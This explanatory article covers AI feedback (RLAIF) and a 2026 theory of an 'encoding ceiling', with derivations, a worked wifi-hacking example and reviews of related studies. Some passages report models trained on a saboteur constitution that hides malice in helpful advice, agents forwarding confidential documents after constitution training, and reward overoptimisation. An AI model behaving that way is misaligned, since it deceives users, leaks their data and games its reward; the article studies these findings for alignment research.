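# Is AI feedback limited by how well a model represents human values?

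## How a model is trained on its own judgments, and why a limit is suspected

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a large language model on a very large body of writing to continue any passage with likely words. The resulting model can answer questions, but it also reproduces whatever the writing contained, including abuse and instructions for crime. Developers therefore add a later stage that trains the model on comparisons of which answer to a request is better. In the dominant form of this stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators make the comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the procedure into four steps: annotators rank answers; developers combine the rankings where several people ranked the same answers; a second model learns from the rankings to score any answer; and training shifts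 the language model towards answers that score well.

In AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model called the judge ranks answers in place of people, and its rankings supply the training signal. The model in training is called the policy, a term for anything that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request. The main attraction of AI feedback is its lower cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. The paper's experiments, run at Google, found no loss of quality. Human evaluators compared summaries with those of a baseline trained only on example answers. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries in 71% of comparisons and the human-feedback model's in 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In dialogues that invited harm, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback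 model's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the baseline.

The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The team replaced those labels with a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English. They started with an assistant that human feedback had already made helpful, gave it requests designed to provoke harm, and prompted it to criticise and rewrite its own answers under randomly chosen principles. When asked "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?", the assistant first recommended an (invented) app. Its rewrite described hacking as an invasion of privacy, advised strongly against it and warned of legal trouble. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage,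 known as AI feedback, an AI judge compared pairs of the new model's answers under a separate set of 16 principles. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the final model markedly more harmless than models trained with human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the use of AI feedback has since expanded from preference labels to rewards based on written rubrics.

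### One round of training

Suppose the policy receives the wifi request. Developers sample two answers, drawing them at random according to the policy's own probabilities. Answer A names an app and explains how to log in. Answer B declines and gives the reasons. The judge then receives a text containing the conversation, one principle from the constitution, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and an unfinished sentence, "The answer is:". Since the judge is a language model, it assigns a probability to each continuation, and developers rescale its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" so that they sum to one. The verdict is the resulting pair of numbers, say 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded verdicts than from rounding them to 0 and 1, and more robust results when they drew a new principle for every comparison.

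The order of the answers can change the judge's verdict, especially when the judge is a smaller model. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaged the two results. They also prompted the judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which consistently increased its agreement with people.

A request, two answers and a verdict make up a preference pair. One way to use a large stock of such pairs is to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number $r$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two rewards into a probability:

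$$P(B \text{ better than } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A verdict of 0.9 for the refusal corresponds to a reward about 2.2 higher than the other answer's. Once the reward model fits the verdicts, reinforcement learning begins. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

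A penalty proportional to the KL divergence keeps the policy close to where it started. The KL divergence measures (in nats) how far training has moved the policy's probabilities from the original ones. Because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, a policy that drifts too far will find answers that score well without being good. Bai and colleagues saw this in models they had trained for too long. Some answers became overly harsh, and others included boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" regardless of the request.

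Direct preference optimization, or DPO, doesn't use the separate reward model. For each pair, the update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is large when the policy's ranking of the two answers, measured relative to its starting point, contradicts the verdict, and small when it matches. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO has the same optimum as maximising the reward under the KL penalty. In the wifi case, both methods make the policy less likely to answer with the app and more likely to refuse. Developers hope that this change carries over to requests about a neighbour's email. They can then sample new answers and begin another round.

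### Who the judge is

AI feedback covers setups that differ in what the policy can learn from the judge. In the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, the judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2 and the policy was the extra-small version. A larger model's judgments can contain information that the smaller model lacks, so the smaller model's improvement in such cases needs no special explanation. Lee and colleagues describe training on AI labels as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's abilities to another.

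In self-generated preference training, the judge is the policy itself or a copy of it. Lee and colleagues came close to this on summarisation, where they used an extra-small judge for an extra-small policy, and people still preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time. They did not count this as strict self-improvement, because the judge had been trained to follow instructions in general, while the policy had been trained on summaries. Their strict test was on helpful dialogue, where the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) was both the starting policy and the judge, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model in 66% of comparisons.

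*Constitutional AI* is an intermediate case. Its judge was typically a pretrained model, and its policy was a model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. Human labels for helpfulness were used to train both the assistant that rewrote the answers and the reward model. The method's success shows that people need not label harm, but it is weaker evidence that a model can improve using only its own judgments.

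### Representations, directions and probes

To explain how a model could judge its own answers, researchers look at what it computes internally. When a model processes the wifi request followed by answer A, each layer produces a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents the request and answer together. Answer B produces a different vector. A direction in the space of these vectors is defined by a fixed set of weights. If each number in a vector is multiplied by its weight and the products are added, the sum measures how far the vector lies along that direction. A direction is a value direction if answers whose vectors lie further along it are reliably less harmful.

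Researchers look for such directions with probes, which are small classifiers. They run pairs of answers labelled by people through the model, store the vectors, and train a probe to predict the labels from the vectors, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe also works on pairs it has not seen, the vectors contain information about the labels.

A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that a probe can decode a preference from the activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge relied on the decoded information to reach its verdict. Its experiments support the first two claims and leave the third open. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), probes read the activations of four judges just before the verdict and predicted whether swapping the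 answers would reverse it. The paper claims only that the probes can predict this reversal. In the wifi example, a probe might correctly identify the refusal as less harmful even though the judge chose it merely because it came second.

### The puzzle and the proposed limit

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) explains why learning from self-judging is puzzling. The same model produces both the answer about the app and the verdict against it. No new information comes in, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. It is odd that the model gave the app answer if it could already tell the answer was harmful, but if it couldn't tell, training on its verdict should be useless.

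People wrote the constitution, so it does add some information from outside the model. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" is one line long and does not define harm. Coyne observes that a model applying a principle to an answer draws on its pretraining data for what the words mean and how people apply them. Most of the content of its judgment must therefore come from the model itself.

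Young argues that a pretrained model's representations encode more about human values than its ordinary answers show, because pretraining rewards likely text and most text has little to do with values. Asking the model directly about harm makes it use this information in its verdict, and training on those verdicts teaches it to use the information in its ordinary answers too.

A competing explanation comes from *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. It attributes self-improvement to good answers being easier to verify than to generate. Both explanations could be true of the same model, but they give different reasons for improvement to stop.

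Young argues that feedback which only moves encoded information into the answers stops helping once all of that information is there. Young measures how much is available by encoding quality (ρ), the correlation between an answer's true quality and the best linear estimate of that quality from the representation. It runs from 0, where the representation holds nothing relevant, to 1, where it holds everything. Young uses a linear model of how representations, verdicts and answers relate to derive the limit that ρ sets on AI feedback, called the encoding ceiling. If this account is right, more preference pairs from the same judge would soon stop helping, while a judge with better representations would help. Young also expects AI feedback to fail on new ethical dilemmas, norms specific to one culture and values that changed after pretraining, and would keep human feedback for those.

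The ceiling rises with model size only if encoding quality does, which the theory assumes but does not prove. Young reports no new experiments and relies on earlier findings. One is the same-size experiment on summaries, which the paper treats as a model judging itself. The dialogue experiment would have been the better example because it used a single checkpoint.

### Encoding, elicitation and accuracy

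AI feedback can be wrong for several reasons, and a poor representation of values is only one of them. Suppose the judge gets the wifi pair wrong and picks the app. The vectors for the two answers may not differ in any way that tracks harm. That is hard to believe for wifi, but quite plausible for a request whose harm depends on a custom that the training text hardly mentions. No prompt can correct this kind of error, which is due to the encoding ceiling. Alternatively, the vectors may differ in the right way, but no wording of the principle makes the verdict use the whole difference. The error is then due to the elicitation limit. The judge can also be wrong without reaching either limit, because the developers did not find a good wording that exists or because the judge favoured whichever answer came first.

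Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, but it doesn't separate the causes. Lee and colleagues define it as the share of answer pairs in which the judge and people preferred the same answer. It matters for training because, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), AI feedback replaces the human comparison probability with a model's, so a bias in the judge can distort the goal of training.

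The standard for judging feedback is itself open to dispute. An annotator's label can stand in for the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about a fact or a community's standards, or count as the decision of a representative public. Coyne shows that published projects differ on which of these they intend. Encoding quality has the same problem, since a correlation with "true quality" has no definite value until someone defines true quality. Young concedes that assuming a single true direction for values is a strong simplification.

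Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how far a judge's verdicts can fall short of what it encodes. They tested 50 openly available judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answers look better on the surface. Averaged over both answer orders, the verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, below chance, while a probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of the probe's lead may come from surface features, because always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this set. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore held usable information on this benchmark even though the verdicts were poor.

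The gap between the probes and the model's verdicts nearly disappears on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and the closest of the tested datasets to the wifi case. Order-averaged verdicts agreed with people 58.2% of the time, and the probes did no better. Both figures are low, which could mean that the model encodes these preferences weakly or just that the labels are noisy. A successful probe also does not show that self-judging could do as well, because the probe learns from human labels, while a model that trains on its own verdicts has only its prompt to guide it.

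## The linear model from which the ceiling is derived

The encoding ceiling comes from a March 2026 preprint by Robin Young. Young reduces a language model to one vector per answer and measures three quantities from that vector, each along its own direction: how good the answer is, how likely the policy is to give it, and how well it does in the judge's comparisons. Training on the judge's verdicts changes the policy's direction. The ceiling depends on how closely the best possible direction can track quality.

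### Assumptions

Let $h$ be the vector that the model computes for a request and an answer. Young's first assumption concerns the answer's true quality, $S$:

$$S = \langle h, v^* \rangle + \varepsilon$$

The angle brackets denote a weighted sum that measures how far $h$ lies along the true value direction $v^*$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the part of quality that $h$ does not capture, which Young treats as random noise with mean zero, unrelated to $h$. Young focuses mainly on safety, so a higher $S$ means a less harmful answer, but the algebra is the same for any value of this form.

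Young next assumes that a generation direction, $w$, determines the probabilities of the policy's ordinary answers. The logarithm of an answer's probability is $\langle h, w \rangle$ plus a constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to a request sum to one. Answers whose vectors lie further along $w$ are therefore more likely.

The last assumption is that a constitution activates its own direction, $v_c$, when the judge reads it. The judge scores each answer by $\langle h, v_c \rangle$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is better than the other. If the refusal in the wifi case scores 1.4 higher than the answer about the app, the judge gives the refusal a probability of 0.80.

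This is the boldest assumption, because a constitution is a text and its effect on a verdict may not amount to a single direction. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) provide some indirect support in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations while it writes, and low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on synthetic texts that reflected a constitution. Both made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, so a vector can evidently reproduce part of a constitution's effect on answers. Their experiments did not test whether a judge that reads the constitution compares answers along such a vector.

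Young can now define encoding quality exactly:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\langle h, v^* \rangle}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The representation accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in quality. With $\rho = 0.8$, that share is 64%, and the other 36% comes from $\varepsilon$.

### What training does to the policy

Young takes the effect of training from a result that Rafailov and colleagues also use. For any reward $r$ and any strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reward contains a part that depends only on the request, the rescaling removes it. In Young's model the reward implied by the verdicts is $\langle h, v_c \rangle$. Substituting this, taking logarithms and writing $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$ gives

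$$\log \pi_{\text{trained}} = \langle h, \; w + \lambda v_c \rangle + \text{constant}$$

Training thus replaces the generation direction $w$ with $w + \lambda v_c$. A strong KL penalty makes $\lambda$ small, so the direction changes little. The result describes the optimum, and Young assumes that training reaches it, setting aside reward hacking, instability and other ways optimisation can fail.

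To find out whether the new policy is better, Young compares the average quality of its answers with that of the original policy's. Let $q = \langle h, v^* \rangle$ be the encoded part of an answer's quality and $s = \langle h, v_c \rangle$ the judge's score for it. The noise has the same average under both policies, so only $q$ matters. Its new average is the old one with each answer weighted by $e^{\lambda s}$:

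$$\frac{E[q\,e^{\lambda s}]}{E[e^{\lambda s}]} \approx \frac{E[q] + \lambda E[qs]}{1 + \lambda E[s]} \approx E[q] + \lambda \big( E[qs] - E[q]E[s] \big)$$

The first step replaces $e^{\lambda s}$ with $1 + \lambda s$, which is accurate when $\lambda$ is small. The last bracket is the covariance of $q$ and $s$. It is positive if the answers that score well with the judge also tend to be good ones. Written in terms of the directions, the condition for improvement is

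$$\langle \Sigma_w v_c, \, v^* \rangle > 0$$

Here $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance matrix of $h$ over the original policy's answers. It shows which features of the answers vary and which vary together. Because this matrix depends on the policy, whether a constitution helps also depends on the policy, and the same direction can help one policy and harm another. Even a perfect judge cannot help if all of a policy's answers to a request are equally harmful, because training has no better answer to favour.

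According to the paper's abstract, AI feedback helps when the constitution's direction $v_c$ correlates with true values better than the generation direction $w$ does, but the inequality does not require this. Even a constitution with direction $w$ would satisfy it, provided that the policy's likelier answers were already somewhat better than its less likely ones. Training would then only make those likelier answers more frequent. $v_c$ must differ from $w$ to support a separate claim, that the judge's verdicts contain information about values that the policy's ordinary answers do not use.

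### Why judging should use more of the encoding

Young expects such a difference because value-neutral text dilutes $w$. A direction that predicts recipes, match reports and code has to capture grammar, topic and style, so only a small part of it can lie along $v^*$. The direction that a constitution activates doesn't have to capture these, so it can lie much closer to $v^*$.

The argument makes a gap plausible but doesn't determine its size. The model assumes how much of $w$ lies along $v^*$ and how much more of $v_c$ does, and these amounts may vary between policies. A policy that has already had safety training has a $w$ closer to $v^*$, which leaves less for AI feedback to add.

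Young also conjectures that values occupy only a few directions in the representation. Distinctions that are common in pretraining text, such as toxic versus non-toxic, should produce large differences between vectors, while rarer, subtler ethical distinctions should produce small ones. Young cites earlier work on refusal and on safety fine-tuning as consistent with this. If the conjecture is right, one model can have a high $\rho$ for obvious harms and a low $\rho$ for subtle ethical judgments, so its ceiling will depend on which value the constitution specifies.

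### An example in two dimensions

Young illustrates the improvement condition with a toy example in two dimensions. We can do the same for the wifi request, using invented numbers. Suppose $h$ has two coordinates, the first measuring how harmless an answer is and the second how directly it gives the user what they asked for. Answer A, which names the app, has the vector $(-1, 1)$. Answer B, the refusal, has $(1, 0)$. Only harmlessness counts as quality here, so $v^* = (1, 0)$.

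Let the generation direction be $w = (0.2, 1)$, which puts most of the weight on directness. Answer A then scores $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$ and answer B scores 0.2. If these are the only two answers, the difference of 0.6 means the policy names the app 65% of the time and refuses the other 35%. The table shows the results under three constitutions with $\lambda = 1$.

| Principle | Direction $v_c$ | Judge's probability for the refusal | Policy's probability of refusing after training |
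|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the less harmful answer | (0.9, 0.4) | 80% | 69% |
| Choose the considerate and useful answer | (0.3, 0.8) | 45% | 31% |
| Choose the answer that does not preach | (−0.5, 0.8) | 14% | 8% |

Under the first principle, the generation direction becomes $(1.1, 1.4)$. The refusal now scores 1.1 and the app scores 0.3, and the policy refuses twice as often as before. The third principle makes the model worse, as expected, because its direction points away from harmlessness.

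The second principle's direction points slightly towards harmlessness, but the model still gets worse. This policy's more direct answers tend to be less harmless, and the principle rewards directness more than harmlessness. The $\Sigma_w$ term in the condition accounts for this correlation. Checking that $v_c$ and $v^*$ point roughly the same way is not enough, because the result also depends on which features occur together in the policy's answers.

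### Harmful constitutions

Young states as a theorem that there are adversarial constitutions that activate antisocial directions, which pretraining encoded from harmful text. This is mathematically unsurprising, since reversing a direction that satisfies the improvement condition gives one that violates it. The linear model cannot be used to identify which texts activate such directions, which is the question of practical interest.

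Young does not expect many deliberate attacks, because installing a malicious constitution requires access to the training pipeline, which limits the threat to insiders, compromised suppliers and organisations that train their own models. Accidents seem more likely. A principle favouring authenticity or respect for the user's autonomy might activate a direction that correlates negatively with safety, and nobody reading the text would notice. Young recommends testing constitutions by their effect on the trained model's behaviour and combining several of them so that no single bad direction dominates.

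*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train three small open models on constitutions for 11 personas, including an openly malicious constitution for a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. The saboteur constitution lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, from 45.9% to 34.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 54.7% to 35.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 43.9% to 35.8% for Gemma 3 4B. Two benevolent constitutions also lowered Qwen's score by about seven points, but left Gemma's about the same or slightly higher.

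These results show that a written constitution can make a model worse. They are weak evidence for Young's account of how this happens, because no judge was involved. A different, larger model wrote the preferred answers while following the constitution, and the model being trained supplied the rejected ones. The saboteur constitution also included instructions to mislead people, so lower truthfulness scores were to be expected.

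*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines accidental harm in versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after reinforcement learning on constitutions that were not malicious. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the versions trained on the two rule-based constitutions took harmful actions, such as forwarding confidential documents to an outside address, in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples, compared with 2.4% for the original model. A version trained on a constitution grounded in values did so in 3.7%, which was not clearly different from the original. None of the trained versions answered plain harmful requests harmfully, so a developer who tested only those requests would have missed the problem.

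### The ceiling theorem

The improvement condition says whether training helps. For the question of how much it can help, Young considers a choice between two answers. Their true qualities, $S_1$ and $S_2$, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_S$. An oracle that sees the true qualities picks the better answer. The best possible judge sees only the encoded parts, $P_1$ and $P_2$, which are the readings along $v^*$. The regret is the average quality lost by relying on this judge instead of the oracle. The theorem says that no constitution can bring the regret below

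$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14159…, not a policy.

The proof uses the average quality of the oracle's choice, which is the larger of two independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_S$. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. The sum averages zero, so only the distance contributes to the average. The difference between the draws is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_S$, so its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that standard deviation, or $2\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$. The average quality of the oracle's choice is half of this, $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$.

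The judge picks the answer with the larger $P$. Since $S = P + \varepsilon$ and the noise is unrelated to $P$, the chosen answer's true quality equals its $P$ on average. The average quality of the judge's choice is therefore the average of the larger of $P_1$ and $P_2$. These are also normal, with standard deviation $\rho\sigma_S$ by the definition of encoding quality, so the same formula gives $\rho\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$. Subtracting this from the average quality of the oracle's choice gives the stated regret.

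A constitution that activates some other direction does no better. Its scores are also computed from $h$ and are independent of the noise, so their correlation with true quality cannot exceed $\rho$, and a lower correlation means a worse choice on average.

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma_S = 1$, the oracle's choices average 0.564 in quality and the judge's average 0.451, so the regret is 0.113. Random choices would average zero, so encoding quality is the fraction of the oracle's advantage over chance that the best judge keeps. This judge would pick the better answer in about 80% of pairs.

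The proof covers a single choice between two answers. Young says standard arguments extend the bound to whole policies but does not give those arguments. The theorem is most open to challenge at the step from a judge's choices to a trained policy's answers.

The claim about model size follows as a corollary, since the minimum regret falls if encoding quality rises with a model's capacity. Raising $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve it, from 0.113 to 0.056. Young finds the condition plausible because larger models have more room to represent values and are trained on more text, and cites Lee and colleagues' finding that larger judges give better results. In the abstract, Young states unconditionally that encoding quality scales with capacity, although the linear model does not link $\rho$ to the number of parameters.

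### When values are not a single straight direction

An appendix relaxes the assumptions one at a time. The simplest change is to let quality be a curved function of the representation, $S = f(h) + \varepsilon$. Improvement still requires $f(h)$ and the judge's score to have a positive covariance over the policy's answers. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, the true direction $v^*$ is replaced by the gradient of $f$ (the direction in which quality rises fastest), averaged over those answers. The linear approximation therefore still works well when the curvature is mild, but it fails when the direction of improvement differs greatly from one answer to another.

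Young's account fails outright for values with an optimal middle amount. The paper's examples are assertiveness, formality and level of detail. Suppose the best level of detail is 1 on some scale and a policy's answers average 0, with some above 1. A constitution that favours detail improves the average answer at first, but worsens the answers that were already too detailed. Once the average passes 1, it does harm overall. Because no fixed direction means "better", the constitution has nothing to retrieve, which Young calls a genuine limitation.

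This is a limitation of the explanation more than of AI feedback itself. A judge given the principle "choose the answer with the right amount of detail" could prefer answers with a moderate amount of detail. Young's generalisation of the third assumption allows such curved verdicts, but the model then provides no reason to think that they use more information than the policy's ordinary answers do.

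Constitutions usually name several values, and Young gives each its own direction, $v^*_i$. To first order, training changes the average of value $i$ by $\lambda \langle \Sigma_w v_c, v^*_i \rangle$. One constitution can therefore raise helpfulness while lowering harmlessness. Such a constitution is harder to recognise as harmful than one that lowers every value, because an overall score may still go up.

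With two values, the result depends on the angle $\theta$ between their directions. In the simple case where the policy's answers vary equally and independently in every direction, the directions that improve both values span $180° - \theta$. At 60° they make up a third of all directions in the plane, and at 120° a sixth. At 180° the values are exactly opposed and no direction improves both. Young writes that most constitutions improve both values when the angle is below 90°. This requires the further assumption that constitutions seldom point the wrong way, because the geometry alone would leave half of all directions harmful even if the two values were identical.

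With three or more values, conflict can arise even if no two of them are directly opposed. Three directions in a plane, each 120° from the next, cancel when added together, so any change that improves two of the values worsens the third. Young proves more generally that no constitution can improve every value if some weighted average of the value directions, with no negative weights, is zero. Young thinks that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty avoid this conflict because they mostly align, but expects only a narrow range of directions to improve all three. If the designers weight the values, the model gives a single best direction for each set of weights. Choosing the weights is a moral decision, which is left implicit in the version with one value direction.

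### The promptable set

So far, the linear model has assumed that the constitution can activate any direction. Real constitutions are texts, and there may be no text that makes a judge compare answers in the ideal way. Young uses the term "promptable set" for the scoring functions that some wording can produce. If the function that measures true quality is outside this set, AI feedback falls short of the optimum even when $\rho = 1$. Young describes encoding and promptability as distinct bottlenecks. Promptability corresponds to the elicitation limit.

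In the linear case the two losses can be separated. Let $\kappa$ be the highest correlation that any wording achieves between the judge's scores and the encoded quality $\langle h, v^* \rangle$. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is then $\kappa\rho$, and the minimum regret is

$$\frac{(1-\kappa\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\rho(1-\kappa)\,\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

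The first term on the right comes from the encoding ceiling and the second from the elicitation limit. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\kappa = 0.9$ and $\sigma_S = 1$, they are 0.113 and 0.045. A better representation reduces the first term, but only a wider promptable set reduces the second, and it does not follow from the model that a better representation would widen that set.

On LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found verdicts far less accurate than probes on the same activations. With the prompts they used, much of the loss therefore came from elicitation, which the encoding ceiling does not explain. It is unknown whether another wording would have recovered the lost accuracy, and Young's model cannot help to find one because it takes the link from text to direction as given. Young says that a complete theory would have to explain how a transformer turns a prompt into a preference, and that no compact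 mathematical account of this exists.

### Repeated rounds

The analysis covers one round of judging and training. Developers often run several rounds, using the trained model as the next judge, and Young sketches two scenarios for how this could turn out.

If the constitution activates the same direction in every round, each round adds another $\lambda v_c$ to the generation direction, turning it further towards $v_c$. In the wifi example, the policy trained under the first principle would refuse 69% of the time after one round, 90% after two and 97% after three. Improvement slows as the generation direction aligns with $v_c$. Young says that it saturates at the ceiling set by encoding quality, but that is accurate only if $v_c$ coincides with $v^*$. Otherwise the policy ends up following the constitution's direction, including its errors.

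In the other scenario, training changes the representations and therefore the direction that the constitution activates. This direction can drift from round to round, possibly towards harmful answers, even though the text of the constitution stays the same. Young recommends monitoring for drift and testing the constitution on models at different stages of training. He does not specify which scenario to expect and leaves the dynamics to future work. The theory is currently compatible with both saturation and collapse, so observing either would not by itself count for or against it.

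### Predictions

Young offers the theory as a way to organise earlier findings and to generate predictions. Besides the expected benefit of larger judges and the expected failure on values that pretraining text barely covers, the main ones are:

- Training helps more when the constitution's direction lies closer to the true value direction.
- Adversarial constitutions make the trained model worse.
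- The gains from AI feedback and human feedback roughly add up.
- The angle between the helpfulness and harmlessness directions, which probes could measure, indicates how severe the trade-off between them is.

Young suggests that AI feedback could handle 95% of cases and human feedback the rest, but gives no source for the figure.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether two values with similar directions in the original model's activations also move together in training. They trained four open models on one value at a time and measured how far each model's behaviour shifted on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The best activation-based measures had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the observed shifts, compared with 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions.

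The first figure supports the idea that the geometry of the representation affects what training does, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained. The second fits Young's admission that the wording of a constitution does not reveal its direction. Neither figure tests the prediction about constitutions, because the models learned from existing preference data and synthetic answers that Liu and colleagues had selected for each value, and no model judged its own answers.

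## What the theorem bounds, and where the argument can fail

Young's ceiling theorem bounds the average quality lost when the best possible judge, rather than an oracle, chooses between two answers. Despite its name, the theorem does not set a level of quality that no amount of training could exceed.

### More answers and more training

Young's proof covers only two answers. With normally distributed qualities it extends easily to more, though the paper does not show this. If $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws, the same reasoning gives an average quality of $m_n\sigma_S$ for the oracle's choice among $n$ answers and $\rho\,m_n\sigma_S$ for the judge's. $m_n$ is 1.54 for ten answers and 2.51 for a hundred. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma_S = 1$, a judge choosing among a hundred answers averages 2.01, well above the 1.54 that an oracle gets from ten.

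For a trained policy, the KL divergence $K$ from the starting policy plays the part of the number of answers. The following derivation is also absent from Young's paper. Suppose the qualities of the starting policy's answers to a request are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_S$. If the reward is true quality, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\lambda S}$. This moves the mean of the normal distribution up by $\lambda\sigma_S^2$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so $K = \lambda^2\sigma_S^2/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives the oracle's gain. The best judge rewards only the encoded part of quality, which has standard deviation $\rho\sigma_S$, and the same steps give its gain:

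$$\text{oracle: } \sigma_S\sqrt{2K} \qquad\qquad \text{AI feedback: } \rho\,\sigma_S\sqrt{2K}$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ again averages zero. For $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma_S = 1$, the gains are:

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with the oracle | Gain with AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.125 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

AI feedback needs 3.125 nats of divergence to reach a gain of 2.0, which the oracle reaches at 2 nats. In general, it needs $1/\rho^2$ times the divergence to achieve the same gain, so encoding quality determines how much improvement a given divergence produces. The shortfall grows with training, from 0.4 at 2 nats to 0.8 at 8, but the answers also improve.

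The square root does not depend on this way of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that with normal rewards no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever information it uses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives limits of the same form for any reward with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence, so a training curve can seem to level off when no limit is near.

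Young's claim that repeated training saturates at the ceiling set by encoding quality therefore needs a further assumption, such as that quality has a maximum. For example, a refusal of the wifi request can only be so harmless, so a policy that always gives the best refusal cannot improve. Even then, $\rho$ does not determine the final level, because it is an average over all the answers in the starting distribution, whereas the final level depends on how well the judge can tell the very best answers apart. Two models with the same $\rho$ could finish at different levels if one makes its mistakes among mediocre answers and the other among excellent ones.

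Young also writes that representation quality is the bottleneck and the amount of preference data is not. Aouad and colleagues find a limit from data as well. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given request, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In their model, knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of the answers in its comparisons. The rule also fit an experiment with real models, where answers do resemble one another. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels, and a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by 38%.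 More data therefore helps only a little, as Young expects, but the reason is unrelated to how a model encodes values.

### Errors that grow under optimisation

Young's first assumption rules out the other way to get a real ceiling, which is for the judge's errors to get worse as training changes the policy. Because $\varepsilon$ is independent of $h$, the encoded part of quality is correct on average for every possible vector, including those the starting policy almost never produces. With the ideal direction, the judge therefore doesn't overrate any vector on average, so training that favours certain vectors cannot favour overrated answers.

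Research on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, usually starts from the opposite arrangement, in which the judge's score is true quality plus an error. Training a policy to get high scores then also favours errors that raise the score. If quality and error are independent and both normal, the average quality of answers with a given score is still a fixed fraction, $\rho^2$, of that score, with each measured from its mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that true quality must then keep rising with the score.

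In their experiments it did not. The team, at OpenAI, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from GPT-3 models. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the team then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, two formulas fitted the gold score, one for picking the best of $n$ samples and one for reinforcement learning:

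$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

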